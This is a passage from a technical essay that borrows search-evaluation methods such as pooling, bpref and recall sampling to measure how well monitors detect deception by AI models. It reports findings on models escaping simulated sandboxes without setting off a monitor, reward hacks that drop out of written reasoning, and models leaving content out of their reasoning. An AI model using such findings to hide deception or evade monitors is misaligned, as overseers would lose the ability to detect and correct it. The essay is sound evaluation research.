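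The bias came from the size of the collection. A sensible search system ranks documents that contain the topic's words first. When a collection doubles in size, the number of these documents roughly doubles too, but the pool chosen for labelling stays as deep as before. In a large enough collection, they fill the pool and push out relevant documents that use other words. Even if nobody makes a mistake, the labels then favour systems that rely on the topic's words.

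Two larger collections, built from 25 million web pages, probably have the same bias. A typical title word appears in almost nine out of ten of their known relevant documents. Yet the 2005 version did fairly well on the leave-out-uniques test, with an average change of 3.9%. Almost all the contributing systems had searched for title words, so they shared the bias, and there was no system like sab05ror1 to reveal it.

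An unusual system can also show that a pool is sound. The researchers built another system like sab05ror1 for a smaller TREC-8 web collection. Assessors read its top 15 unjudged documents for each topic and found, on average, less than one new relevant document per topic.

In monitoring, suspicious wording, such as talk of hiding something from the user, might play the same role as title words. Suppose 400 of 100,000 transcripts contain such wording and every monitor ranks these first. A pool of 1,000 transcripts to label then includes all 400 and 600 less obvious ones. In a million transcripts of the same kind, 4,000 contain suspicious wording, and a pool of 1,000 may contain nothing else. A monitor that specialised in detecting deception without such wording would do badly on that pool, and collecting more traffic without adding assessors would make this problem worse.

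Trying to find as many positives as possible can also distort a pool. *Building Reusable Test Collections* describes methods that send assessors more documents from whichever system has recently supplied the most relevant ones. In one simulation, a system had 98 relevant documents in its top 100 for a topic with 324 relevant documents in total. Assessors following such a method kept returning to that system, which supplied a third of the relevant documents they found. The paper concludes that the goal is an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than the largest one. A team that reads more of the transcripts flagged by the monitor with the best hit rate runs the same risk.

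### Old pools and new kinds of system

Activation monitors are a newer kind of system than text monitors, just as neural systems are a newer kind of search system. The search systems of 1999 mostly matched words, whereas neural systems compare representations of meaning and can retrieve a relevant document that shares no words with the topic. Many researchers therefore suspected that the old pools would penalise neural systems.

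Voorhees and colleagues tested this on TREC-8 by running three neural systems and two modern keyword systems on its topics. They pooled the top 50 documents from these systems with those from 52 systems from 1999 that hadn't contributed to the original pools. The combined pool included 3,842 documents that nobody had judged. New assessors read them all and found only 158 relevant ones, with none for 18 of the 50 topics.

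The researchers then ranked all 134 systems twice, with the old labels and with the enlarged set, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.9933 for MAP and 0.9991 for precision in the top ten. The 134 systems form 8,911 pairs, so only about 30 pairs changed order under MAP. The 1999 collection was therefore fair to systems that used methods invented later.

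This is the best evidence that pool bias need not be serious, but several features of the experiment make the result hard to extend to monitors. The neural systems weren't very strong, because their makers had trained them on other data and didn't adapt them to these topics. The best one ranked 52nd under the old labels. Stronger systems might have retrieved more of the relevant documents that the pools had missed, although Voorhees and colleagues think this would be unlikely to change much.

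People also found many of the relevant documents in the original pools. Thirteen of the 1999 submissions were manual, meaning someone intervened in the search, in some cases by rewording queries and reading results. Of the 4,728 known relevant documents, 1,131 came only from manual submissions. Pooling the neural systems' results instead recovered fewer than 100 of these. A monitor evaluation that pools only automatic flags has no equivalent of these searchers unless someone also investigates the traffic by hand.

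Averaging over 50 topics also hid some large changes. One topic had 28 known relevant documents, and the new assessors found four more. A neural system rose 53 places in the ranking for that topic, although its average precision only increased from 0.0022 to 0.0188. A monitor test with only one topic has no other topics to average out such a change.

Voorhees and colleagues acknowledge that a system could still get an unfair score if it found many unknown relevant documents and ranked them above most of the known ones, on enough topics to matter. They call such a system "magical" and consider it improbable in search, but an activation monitor would do something very similar if it caught deception that leaves no trace in the text.

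Less thorough pools have shown more bias. Nelson and colleagues compared 11 search systems on four datasets. The systems came from six families, five built on different neural models and one on keywords. They pooled the top 100 documents from each system and had a language model label all of them. For each family in turn, they then counted the documents that only that family had contributed as not relevant, and checked whether any two systems swapped places in the ranking.

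| Dataset | Pairs that changed order | Largest loss in score |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 0.008 |

nDCG@10 rates the quality of the first ten results from 0 to 1. Incomplete pools caused 19 ranking errors across three datasets. These errors are relative to the language model's own labels, which may also be wrong, but the comparison still isolates the effect of leaving documents out. Natural Questions was hardly affected, which the researchers link to greater overlap between the families' results.

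Nelson and colleagues fix this by labelling the new documents that each additional system retrieves, which removed all 19 errors. Because the systems retrieved many of the same documents, this took 650,421 judgments across the four datasets instead of the 1,907,400 needed to evaluate every system separately. The method covers only documents that at least one system retrieved, so Nelson and colleagues overstate it when they say it ensures that no relevant document goes unassessed. In the invented traffic, the 20 deceptive transcripts that neither monitor flags would stay unlabelled.

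### Positives that a text monitor found

The positives used to evaluate deception monitors often come from a pool, though evaluators seldom describe them that way. Developers typically have one advanced model review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A developer who wants real examples of misbehaviour will naturally start with the cases such a text monitor has flagged, have people confirm them, and use the confirmed cases to test other monitors.

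These labels match the first row of the table for A and B. The text monitor's recall is 100% because it supplied every positive, so no other monitor can beat it on recall. A perfect monitor, which would flag exactly the 100 deceptive transcripts, would also have 100% recall, but 40 of its flags would count as false alarms and its measured precision would be 60%. A developer might conclude that it added only noise to the text monitor.

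AISI's December 2026 findings suggest that text monitors may be missing a growing share of positives. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, draws on AISI's pre-release model tests. It concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

In one experiment, researchers told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach and do. A monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model whose developer AISI didn't name.

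The researchers had set the task, so they knew what the model was trying to do and could count these silent escapes. An evaluator who relied on the monitor's flags would have labelled at least 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts as harmless. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so a pool of its flags would contain too large a share of elaborate escapes, much as AQUAINT's pools contained too many documents with title words.

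These percentages show that a pool built from one monitor's flags can miss a much larger share of the positives when the subject model changes, even if the monitor stays the same. They don't describe normal use, because AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which the model refused.

### Positives that the model admitted

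A pool of transcripts in which the model admits the deception in its written reasoning favours monitors that respond to mentions of deception, whether they read the text or the activations.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of positives leaving such a pool. It concerns reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut that earns credit for a task without doing it as intended. Google examined a small training run that had put pressure on the model's written reasoning and wasn't part of any production model. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

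For example, suppose that the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period early in training, and that the number later rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from 112 to about 459, while admitted ones would fall from 888 to about 801. Someone counting only the admitted shortcuts would report a 10% improvement.

The ranking of monitors can change too. If s is the share of positives that the model doesn't mention, a monitor's recall is

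recall = (1 − s) × (recall on admitted cases) + s × (recall on unmentioned cases)

Suppose a text monitor catches 90% of admitted cases and 10% of unmentioned ones, while an activation monitor catches 60% of admitted cases and 80% of unmentioned ones. These four rates are invented, but the values of s come from Google.

| | Text monitor | Activation monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on admitted cases only | 90% | 60% |
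| True recall, s = 11.2% | 81% | 62% |
| True recall, s = 36.4% | 61% | 67% |

The text monitor is better at the start of training and worse at the end, but a test on admitted cases gives the same result both times. With other rates, the text monitor might remain better throughout. A test set of only admitted cases can't show which happens, because it doesn't measure either monitor's recall on unmentioned cases.

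Google also found that in a comparable run, where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, and that developers can slow the loss of admitted cases by not training against a model's reasoning.

Other changes may still shrink the pool. According to 凤凰网's account of AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Previously tested models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how often models do so in real use, and the maths results don't show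 that models can deceive someone without written reasoning.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) link both abilities to ordinary steps in building better models. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what it writes. They call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

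A developer may not notice when a model gains this control. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its reasoning better than any model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet. Anyone collecting admitted deceptions from the model then would have had no warning that the collection might be selective.

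### Organisms that state their beliefs

Cooney and colleagues also formed a pool by keeping only the denials in which a model organism's reasoning showed the hidden belief. Their training had already taught the organisms to write that belief down. They gave an ordinary model a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected its answers and reasoning, and had a second model edit them to fit the intended behaviour more consistently. They then trained the organism on the results without the system prompt.

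One of the four detectors was a language model that read the answer and the reasoning, but not the system prompt, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the subject model was to have lied. Every positive transcript contained a written sign of the belief that this judge checked for, which partly explains why it outperformed the other three detectors by a wide margin.

The effect on the activation probes is harder to predict. One of them skips the reasoning, so it doesn't read the written sign of the belief directly. But a model that has just stated a belief may represent it more clearly while answering than one that hasn't, so the filter could also raise the probes' scores, though probably by less. Nobody can measure the difference without labels for the discarded denials, where the researchers had no good evidence of belief.

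Cooney and colleagues used a more neutral rule for Varied Deception, their collection of prompted lies. They kept a trivia question only if the subject model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, then told the model to be honest or to lie. This selection did not depend on any detector or on the model's written reasoning, but the lies are artificial.

### Checking a deception pool for bias

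An evaluator who records where each positive came from can adapt the leave-out-uniques test to sources of labels. They delete the positives that only the written reasoning revealed, rescore every monitor, and check whether the ranking changes. They can then do the same for positives found only by a text monitor, only by an activation monitor, or only by other means, such as employee reports. If removing one source's unique positives reverses the order of two monitors, the comparison between them depends on how the evaluator found the positives.

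The experience with AQUAINT suggests adding at least one monitor that works quite differently from the rest and having assessors read its highest-scoring unjudged transcripts. If assessors confirm deception in many of a probe's top-scoring transcripts that the text monitors missed, the existing labels are unfair to probes. If they confirm few, the labels may be adequate, or the assessors may be unable to recognise the deception. For introspective lies, the assessors would also need evidence from outside the transcript.

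## How should unlabelled transcripts count in a monitor's score?

Even with a well-chosen pool, a new monitor will flag transcripts that nobody has labelled. If assessors have read only monitor A's flags, they have judged 300 of monitor B's 1,000 flags and found 40 of them deceptive. The other 700 are unjudged. B's precision is therefore

precision = (40 + 700 × u) / 1,000

where u is the unknown share of the 700 that are deceptive. An evaluator can count the unjudged transcripts as negative, drop them, report the best and worst cases, or estimate u from a random sample. Each treatment amounts to a different choice of u.

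| Treatment | Value of u | B's precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count as negative | 0% | 4% |
| Drop | 13%, as in the 300 judged flags | 13% |
| Best and worst case | Anything from 0% to 100% | 4% to 74% |
| Read 100 at random, find 3 deceptive | 3% | 6.1% |
| Truth | 2.9% | 6% |

Monitor A's precision is 6% however we count unlabelled transcripts, because assessors have labelled every transcript it flagged. Dropping the unlabelled transcripts makes monitor B look more than twice as precise as A, although their true precision is the same.

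Dropping the unjudged flags overstates B's precision here because the 300 judged flags aren't typical of B's flags. Both monitors flagged them, and agreement between two monitors is evidence of deception. Counting unjudged flags as negative is closer to the truth because positives are rare. It can only understate B's precision, which is therefore at least 4%.

The true precision lies between the worst and best cases, but they are too far apart to be much use. For recall they are even further apart. If the 700 were all honest and the 98,300 transcripts that neither monitor flagged were all deceptive, B's recall would be 0.04%. If the 700 were all deceptive and the 98,300 all honest, it would be 97%. Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat (2015), in *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments*, consider the same three treatments for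 search engines (counting unlabelled items as negative, dropping them, and calculating bounds) and conclude that all three have drawbacks.

Reading a random sample of 100 of B's unjudged flags would take two hours at 50 transcripts an hour. If three were positive, that would be consistent with a u between about 0.6% and 8.5%, so B's precision would probably lie between 4.4% and 10%. That range is far narrower than 4% to 74%, and it doesn't depend on how A chose its flags.

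### Bpref and its correction

Some scores ignore unjudged items by design. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed bpref (binary preference), which depends only on the order of the judged documents in a ranking. For a topic with R known relevant documents,

bpref = (1/R) × Σ [1 − n(r)/R]

The sum runs over the relevant documents the system retrieved. For each such document r, n(r) is the number of the first R judged irrelevant documents that rank above it. A relevant document with no judged irrelevant documents above it contributes 1, and one the system didn't retrieve contributes 0. With only one or two relevant documents, this formula compares very few pairs, so the paper's experiments used a variant, bpref-10, which replaces R with 10 + R inside the sum.

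The program that computed bpref contained a mistake, which came to light in 2005 when Ian Soboroff of NIST, the institute that runs TREC, couldn't make sense of part of the code. Buckley (2005), in *bpref bug*, illustrates it with a system that retrieves one judged irrelevant document, followed by four relevant ones. It misses two other relevant documents and three irrelevant ones. The program divided by the number of irrelevant documents that the system had retrieved, which was 1, so each relevant document earned 1 − 1/1 = 0 and the system scored zero. Yet the system had correctly put four relevant documents ahead of the three irrelevant ones that it left out. The corrected formula uses N, the number of judged irrelevant documents whether retrieved or not:

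bpref = (1/R) × Σ [1 − n(r)/min(R, N)]

Here R is 6 and N is 4, so each of the four retrieved relevant documents earns 3/4 and the score is 3/6, or 0.5. *Common Evaluation Measures*, TREC's appendix of definitions, gives this version and notes that people usually cite a different one.

The mistake in bpref hardly mattered for lists of 1,000 documents, but in a competition where systems returned only 20 documents per topic, the corrected scores averaged 50% higher. A monitor may also flag only a few transcripts, so an evaluator who borrows bpref should use the corrected version and apply it to all the transcripts sorted by score.

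The eight transcripts below, ranked by a monitor's scores, show how the formulas differ. All but the one at rank 7 were in the pool, and the assessors read a random sample of the pool.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | deceptive | unjudged | honest | deceptive | unjudged | honest | outside the pool | deceptive |

The three deceptive transcripts have zero, one and two judged honest transcripts ranked above them. With R = 3 and N = 2, the corrected bpref is (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.5. The 2004 formula gives (1 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 0.67, because the transcript at rank 8 adds 1/3 to the sum despite ranking below every judged honest transcript.

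When the judged negatives don't outnumber the R judged positives, as here, the corrected bpref equals the AUROC on the judged transcripts. Monitor tests on real traffic will usually have far more negatives than positives, so bpref will count only the R highest-scoring judged negatives. The score then depends mainly on the top of the list, where reviewers would spend their time.

### Inferred average precision

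Average precision, the score that MAP averages, is (1 + 2/4 + 3/8)/3 = 0.625 for this list if the three unlabelled transcripts count as honest. Dropping them raises it to (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 = 0.756. Researchers call the shortened ranking a condensed list.

Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, estimate the average precision that complete judgments of the pool would give. They start from a random experiment: pick a relevant document at random, pick a rank at random from those down to and including its own, and check whether the document at that rank is relevant. The average result of this experiment is the average precision. When some labels are missing, the expected precision at a relevant document at rank k is

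1/k + (d/k) × (r + ε)/(r + h + 2ε)

Of the k − 1 documents above rank k, d were in the pool, and assessors have judged r of those relevant and h irrelevant. The small constant ε only prevents division by zero when they have judged none. The first term is for the document at rank k, which is known to be relevant. The second term applies the share of relevant documents among those judged to all d pooled documents, and counts documents outside the pool as irrelevant.

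Without ε, the transcript at rank 1 gets 1, the one at rank 4 gets 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.625, and the one at rank 8 gets 1/8 + 6/8 × 2/4 = 0.5. The inferred average precision is the mean of these three values, 0.708, which lies between the results of the two simpler treatments.

The formula works only if the evaluator knows which unlabelled items were in the pool. When NIST (2006) added the measure to its scoring program, it introduced a label of −1 for documents in the pool that nobody had judged. A monitor dataset would need a similar mark to distinguish transcripts that a random draw left out from transcripts that nobody considered.

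Counting every unlabelled transcript as honest also doesn't always give the lowest possible average precision. Doing so for all three here gives 0.625, but if only the one at rank 7 is deceptive, the result is (1 + 2/4 + 3/7 + 4/8)/4 = 0.607. The score falls because there is now one more positive that the monitor should have ranked highly. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*, found the same problem with nDCG, which compares the top of a ranking with an ideal ranking. Guaranteed bounds on nDCG are often too wide to be informative. For plain precision, counting every unlabelled transcript as honest does give the lowest score, because precision doesn't depend on how many positives exist.

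### Random gaps

Buckley and Voorhees tested their measure by deleting judgments from three TREC collections, each with between 73 and 124 systems. For every topic, they separately shuffled the documents judged relevant and those judged irrelevant. They kept the first 90% of each list, then 80%, and so on down to 1%, but always kept at least one relevant and ten irrelevant documents. At each step they ranked the systems again and used Kendall's τ to compare the result with the ranking from all the judgments. They treated rankings with a τ above 0.9 as equivalent.

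Bpref-10 stayed above 0.9 until only half of the judgments were left in the noisiest collection, and until only a quarter were left in TREC-8. MAP's rankings became unreliable sooner. Its scores also fell steadily as judgments were removed, because it counts relevant documents as irrelevant once their judgments are deleted. Results from the smallest sets are weak evidence about the effect of missing labels, because with 5% of the judgments, between 26% and 40% of topics had only one relevant document, and any measure is unstable with so few.

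Scores can be inaccurate even when the ranking is stable. Yilmaz and Aslam repeated the experiment on TREC-8 and measured how far each score was from the MAP computed from all the judgments.

| Judgments kept | Typical error of bpref-10 | Typical error of inferred average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.148 | 0.027 |
| 5% | 0.197 | 0.046 |

These are root-mean-square errors, for systems whose true MAP was at most about 0.4. Bpref isn't meant to estimate MAP, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Bpref-10 and inferred average precision ranked systems about equally well, with a τ of 0.81 and 0.84 respectively when 5% of the judgments remained. But when the absolute score matters, as it does for monitors, a random sample with a formula designed for it is much better than a score that ignores unjudged items.

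### Biased gaps

When a new monitor's flags lack labels, it is usually because the older monitors didn't flag those transcripts, so the labels aren't missing at random. Buckley and Voorhees write that bpref is valid if, at a given rank in a system's list, relevant and irrelevant documents are equally likely to be in the pool. They warn that a good but novel system might break this condition.

When assessors label only the transcripts that monitor A flags, they can miss most of monitor B's false alarms. B flags 60 deceptive transcripts, of which they have labelled 40 (67%), and 940 honest ones, of which they have labelled 260 (28%). Any score that ignores the unlabelled transcripts therefore makes B look better than it is.

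Sakai (2009), in *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, later imitated such gaps in search engine experiments by reducing the number of systems that contributed to the pool, or the number of documents taken from each, instead of deleting judgments at random. Earlier studies had found that condensed lists were the best simple treatment for random gaps. With biased gaps, condensed versions of average precision and two other measures were no longer reliably better than the originals, although condensed average precision still generally beat bpref.

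In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007) instead predicted the missing labels from the existing ones. This was more accurate than bpref, especially when the labels were plentiful but strongly biased against some systems. The method works only if the existing labels contain enough to learn from, which is doubtful for a kind of deception that no earlier monitor has caught.

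Fröbe and colleagues give a real example from the COVID-19 collection, where three neural systems built after the original evaluation returned many articles that nobody had judged. Other researchers later judged these articles, so the treatments of unjudged articles can be checked against those judgments. The scores below are nDCG for the first ten results.

| System | Unjudged results | Counted as irrelevant | Dropped | After judging |
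|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.555 |
| Best system in the first TREC round | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

Counting unjudged articles as irrelevant ranked ANCE below the best TREC system, though ANCE was clearly better, and dropping them ranked TAS-B above that system, though TAS-B was much worse. A quarter of the unjudged articles turned out to be at least partly relevant, compared with 37% of the judged articles in the original pool.

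Fröbe and colleagues propose filling in missing labels at random, about 1,000 times, and examining the spread of the resulting scores. The probability of each label is the average of its share among all judged documents and its share among the system's own judged results. Their best estimates were 0.747 for ANCE, 0.741 for ColBERT and 0.633 for TAS-B, which rank all three correctly against the TREC system. For TAS-B, however, the estimate was slightly further from the true score than the score from counting unjudged documents as irrelevant.

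The method still relies on judged items. Applied to B's precision, it would average the 6% of A's flags that are deceptive with the 13% of B's judged flags, giving a u of 9.7% and a precision of 10.8%. That is better than dropping the unjudged flags but nearly twice the true figure. Inferred average precision can't fix B's score either, because nobody drew a random sample from a pool that included B's flags. Someone has to read some of B's 700 unjudged transcripts to estimate how many are deceptive.

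### Treating all unlabelled traffic as honest

Many developers have a small set of confirmed positives and a large amount of unlabelled traffic, which machine learning researchers call the positive-unlabelled setting. The usual shortcut is to treat all the unlabelled examples as negatives. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) shows how this changes the measured performance.

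Let p be the base rate in the unlabelled traffic, and suppose that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. Measuring AUROC means comparing a random labelled positive with a random unlabelled transcript. With probability 1 − p, the unlabelled transcript really is negative, and the positive scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUROC. With probability p, it is another positive, and either one is equally likely to score higher. Therefore

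measured AUROC = (1 − p) × AUROC + p/2

If p is 1% and the true AUROC is 0.95, the measured AUROC is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.005 = 0.9455. This error of less than half a percentage point is negligible for most purposes. The ranking of monitors tested on the same data doesn't change, because p is the same for each.

Errors among the labelled positives do more damage. If only a share b of them are real positives and the rest are ordinary negatives, then

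measured AUROC = 1/2 + (b − p) × (AUROC − 1/2)

With b at 90% and p still at 1%, the true score of 0.95 is measured as 0.90. Ten mislabelled cases in a set of 100 positives therefore lower the measured score far more than 1,000 stray positives among 100,000 supposed negatives. Jain and colleagues show how to reverse both effects, but the correction requires b and p, and a developer with unlabelled traffic doesn't know p.

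Both formulas also depend on the labelled positives being typical of deceptive transcripts. Suppose 40% of deceptive transcripts contain an open admission, and a monitor separates these from honest transcripts with an AUROC of 0.99. For the other 60%, its AUROC is 0.70. Its true overall AUROC is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.816, but if every labelled positive came from the first group, the test would give about 0.99. This error of about 0.17 is nearly 40 times as large as the one from stray positives, and no correction for p will remove it. So if the positives all came from one text monitor or from the model's own admissions, cleaning up the negatives is a poor use of assessors' time.

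### Thresholds set on ordinary chats

Stray positives matter more for the false positive rate than for AUROC. If a developer counts all unlabelled transcripts as honest,

measured false positive rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate

Monitor B flags 1% of the invented traffic, only slightly more than its true false positive rate of 0.94%. If 1% of the traffic were positive and recall were still 60%, unlabelled positives would account for 0.6 percentage points of the 1% flagged, and the true false positive rate would be only 0.4%. A perfect monitor, which flags every positive and nothing else, would then appear to have a false positive rate of 1%.

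A monitor's threshold is often set on ordinary chats. Any deceptive chats among them push the threshold up, so the monitor flags fewer chats than intended and misses more deception. How much more it misses depends on the monitor. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents that use tools, tested a probe for falsified reports with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the positives when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. For such a probe, even a few deceptive chats in the data used to set the threshold could lower recall considerably.

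Treating unlabelled transcripts as negatives is especially risky when the calibration set is small. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent negatives, with the threshold set at the highest score among them, to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%. The guarantee holds only if all 59 are real negatives from the same kind of traffic the monitor will run on. At a base rate of 1%, the chance that 59 random transcripts include at least one positive is about 45%. If they do, the threshold is at least as high as the score of a randomly chosen positive, and on average the monitor will catch no more than about half of the other positives.

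A mismatch between the chats and the real traffic may be a bigger problem than stray positives. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection. The detectors flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts but more than 5% of prompts from real users, which tended to score higher. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts gave rates closer to 5% on another, though not exactly 5%.

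Even two sets of real conversations can produce considerably different flag rates at the same threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set its thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, after removing conversations marked as toxic. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection. With the thresholds raised to flag 1% of the LMSYS messages, a linear probe missed 326 of 344 test requests, up from 270. Removing conversations marked as toxic takes out likely positives, but also harmless messages that look suspicious, which are the negatives most likely to set off false alarms in use.

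Mistakes in calibration can distort a monitor's score just as much. A 2025 study of deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the study, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the recall was 73.2%.

Checking for stray positives takes little time. If a threshold flags 1% of 10,000 supposedly honest chats, an assessor can read those 100 in about two hours, remove any that are deceptive, and reset the threshold. However, this doesn't remove introspective lies or make the chats more like a coding agent's traffic.

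## How can recall be estimated when nobody knows how many deceptive transcripts exist?

Recall depends on positives that nobody has found, and people who have seen only the retrieved ones tend to estimate it badly. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The case file held almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, and an IBM program could retrieve any document containing given words. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each question. Paralegals ran the searches and revised them until a lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

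On average, 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, but recall was only 20%. For one request, every retrieved document was relevant, but recall was 2.8%. The lawyers had seen only the documents the searches returned, so they couldn't tell how many relevant ones were missing.

To estimate recall, Blair and Maron needed to count the relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of all documents were relevant, so a random sample from the whole file would have needed to be very large. They instead sampled parts of the file where they expected to find many relevant documents. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that their own searches hadn't retrieved them. Blair and Maron didn't count relevant documents in the rest of the file, so the true recall may have been even lower than 20%.

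In American lawsuits, each side must search its own files for documents the other side requests, and may have to show that the search was adequate. Lawyers and search researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate recall without reading every document. Applying these methods to monitors is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Sampling the discarded documents

A common check is to read a random sample of the documents that a search left out. The share of these that are relevant is the elusion rate, which Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define as

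elusion = FN / (FN + TN)

FN is the number of relevant documents left out, and TN is the number of irrelevant documents left out. For a monitor, elusion is the share of unflagged transcripts that are deceptive.

Low elusion does not imply high recall. Of the 99,000 transcripts Monitor B leaves unflagged, 40 are deceptive, so its elusion is 0.04%, yet it misses 40% of the deceptive transcripts. Even a monitor that never flags anything has an elusion of only 0.1%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn lawyers against mistaking low elusion for high recall, using an example in which an elusion of 5% corresponds to a recall of 55%.

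A random sample of discarded documents can be used to estimate how many relevant ones a search missed, but it may contain few of them. In the patent dispute *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), Deal Genius read 2,397 emails at random from about 590,000 that its searches had left out, and found two relevant ones, an elusion of 0.08%. The discarded set later grew to 662,502 emails, which at that rate would contain about 530 relevant ones. O2COOL then asked for one more search, which returned 28 emails that were all relevant and had not been in the sample.

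The court's special master, who was supervising the exchange of documents, thought this cast doubt on the test. But the sample covered only 0.4% of the discarded emails, so even a perfect test would have missed all 28 about 89% of the time. The estimate of 530 had already implied that many relevant emails were missing. That estimate was very uncertain, though, because finding two relevant emails in a sample of 2,397 is consistent with a total of anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. The targeted search was a much better way to find relevant emails, but it couldn't show how many remained.

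### The cost of a simple random sample

The most direct way to estimate recall is to label a random sample of all the traffic and see what share of its positives the monitor flagged. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the variance of this estimate for a large sample:

variance = R(1 − R) / (N × base rate)

R is the true recall and N is the number of labels. The sample contains about N × base rate positives, and only these provide information about recall, so the formula is the usual variance of a proportion with the number of positives in place of the sample size.

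A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate. To estimate a recall of 60% to within 10 percentage points, an evaluator needs

0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 / 0.1)² ≈ 92 positives

At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 92 positives takes about 92,000 labels, or 1,840 hours of reading at 50 transcripts an hour. That figure is for estimating recall on a continuing stream of traffic. If the evaluator only needs the monitor's recall on one fixed set of 100,000 transcripts, about 48,000 labels are enough, because reading nearly half the set leaves fewer positives unread.

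*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) points out that the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the base rate. If one transcript in a million were deceptive, the same precision would require 92 million labels.

Lawyers often sample 385 or 2,400 documents, which supposedly gives a margin of error of 5 or 2 percentage points. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object that these margins don't apply to recall, where the real margins are several times larger. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that a 5-point margin on recall requires 385 relevant documents in the sample, however many documents it takes to find them. In the invented traffic, finding 385 deceptive transcripts would take a sample of 385,000. A sample of 385 would contain no deceptive ones about two times in three.

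The false positive rate is much easier to estimate than recall. When deceptive transcripts are rare, it is close to the share of traffic the monitor flags, which the developer can count without reading any transcripts. *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*, published by Statistics Canada, describes the same difference in a method for matching records about the same person. A quick rule first discards most pairs of records. Because true matches are so rare, the number of pairs the rule keeps almost determines its false positive rate, but the number of matches it loses is much harder to estimate.

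### Reading every flag and sampling the rest

An evaluator needs fewer labels if the flagged and unflagged transcripts are treated separately. Suppose assessors read all 1,700 transcripts that A or B flagged and find 80 positives, which leaves no uncertainty about that group. They then read a random 3,000 of the other 98,300, for a total of 4,700 labels, or 94 hours of work.

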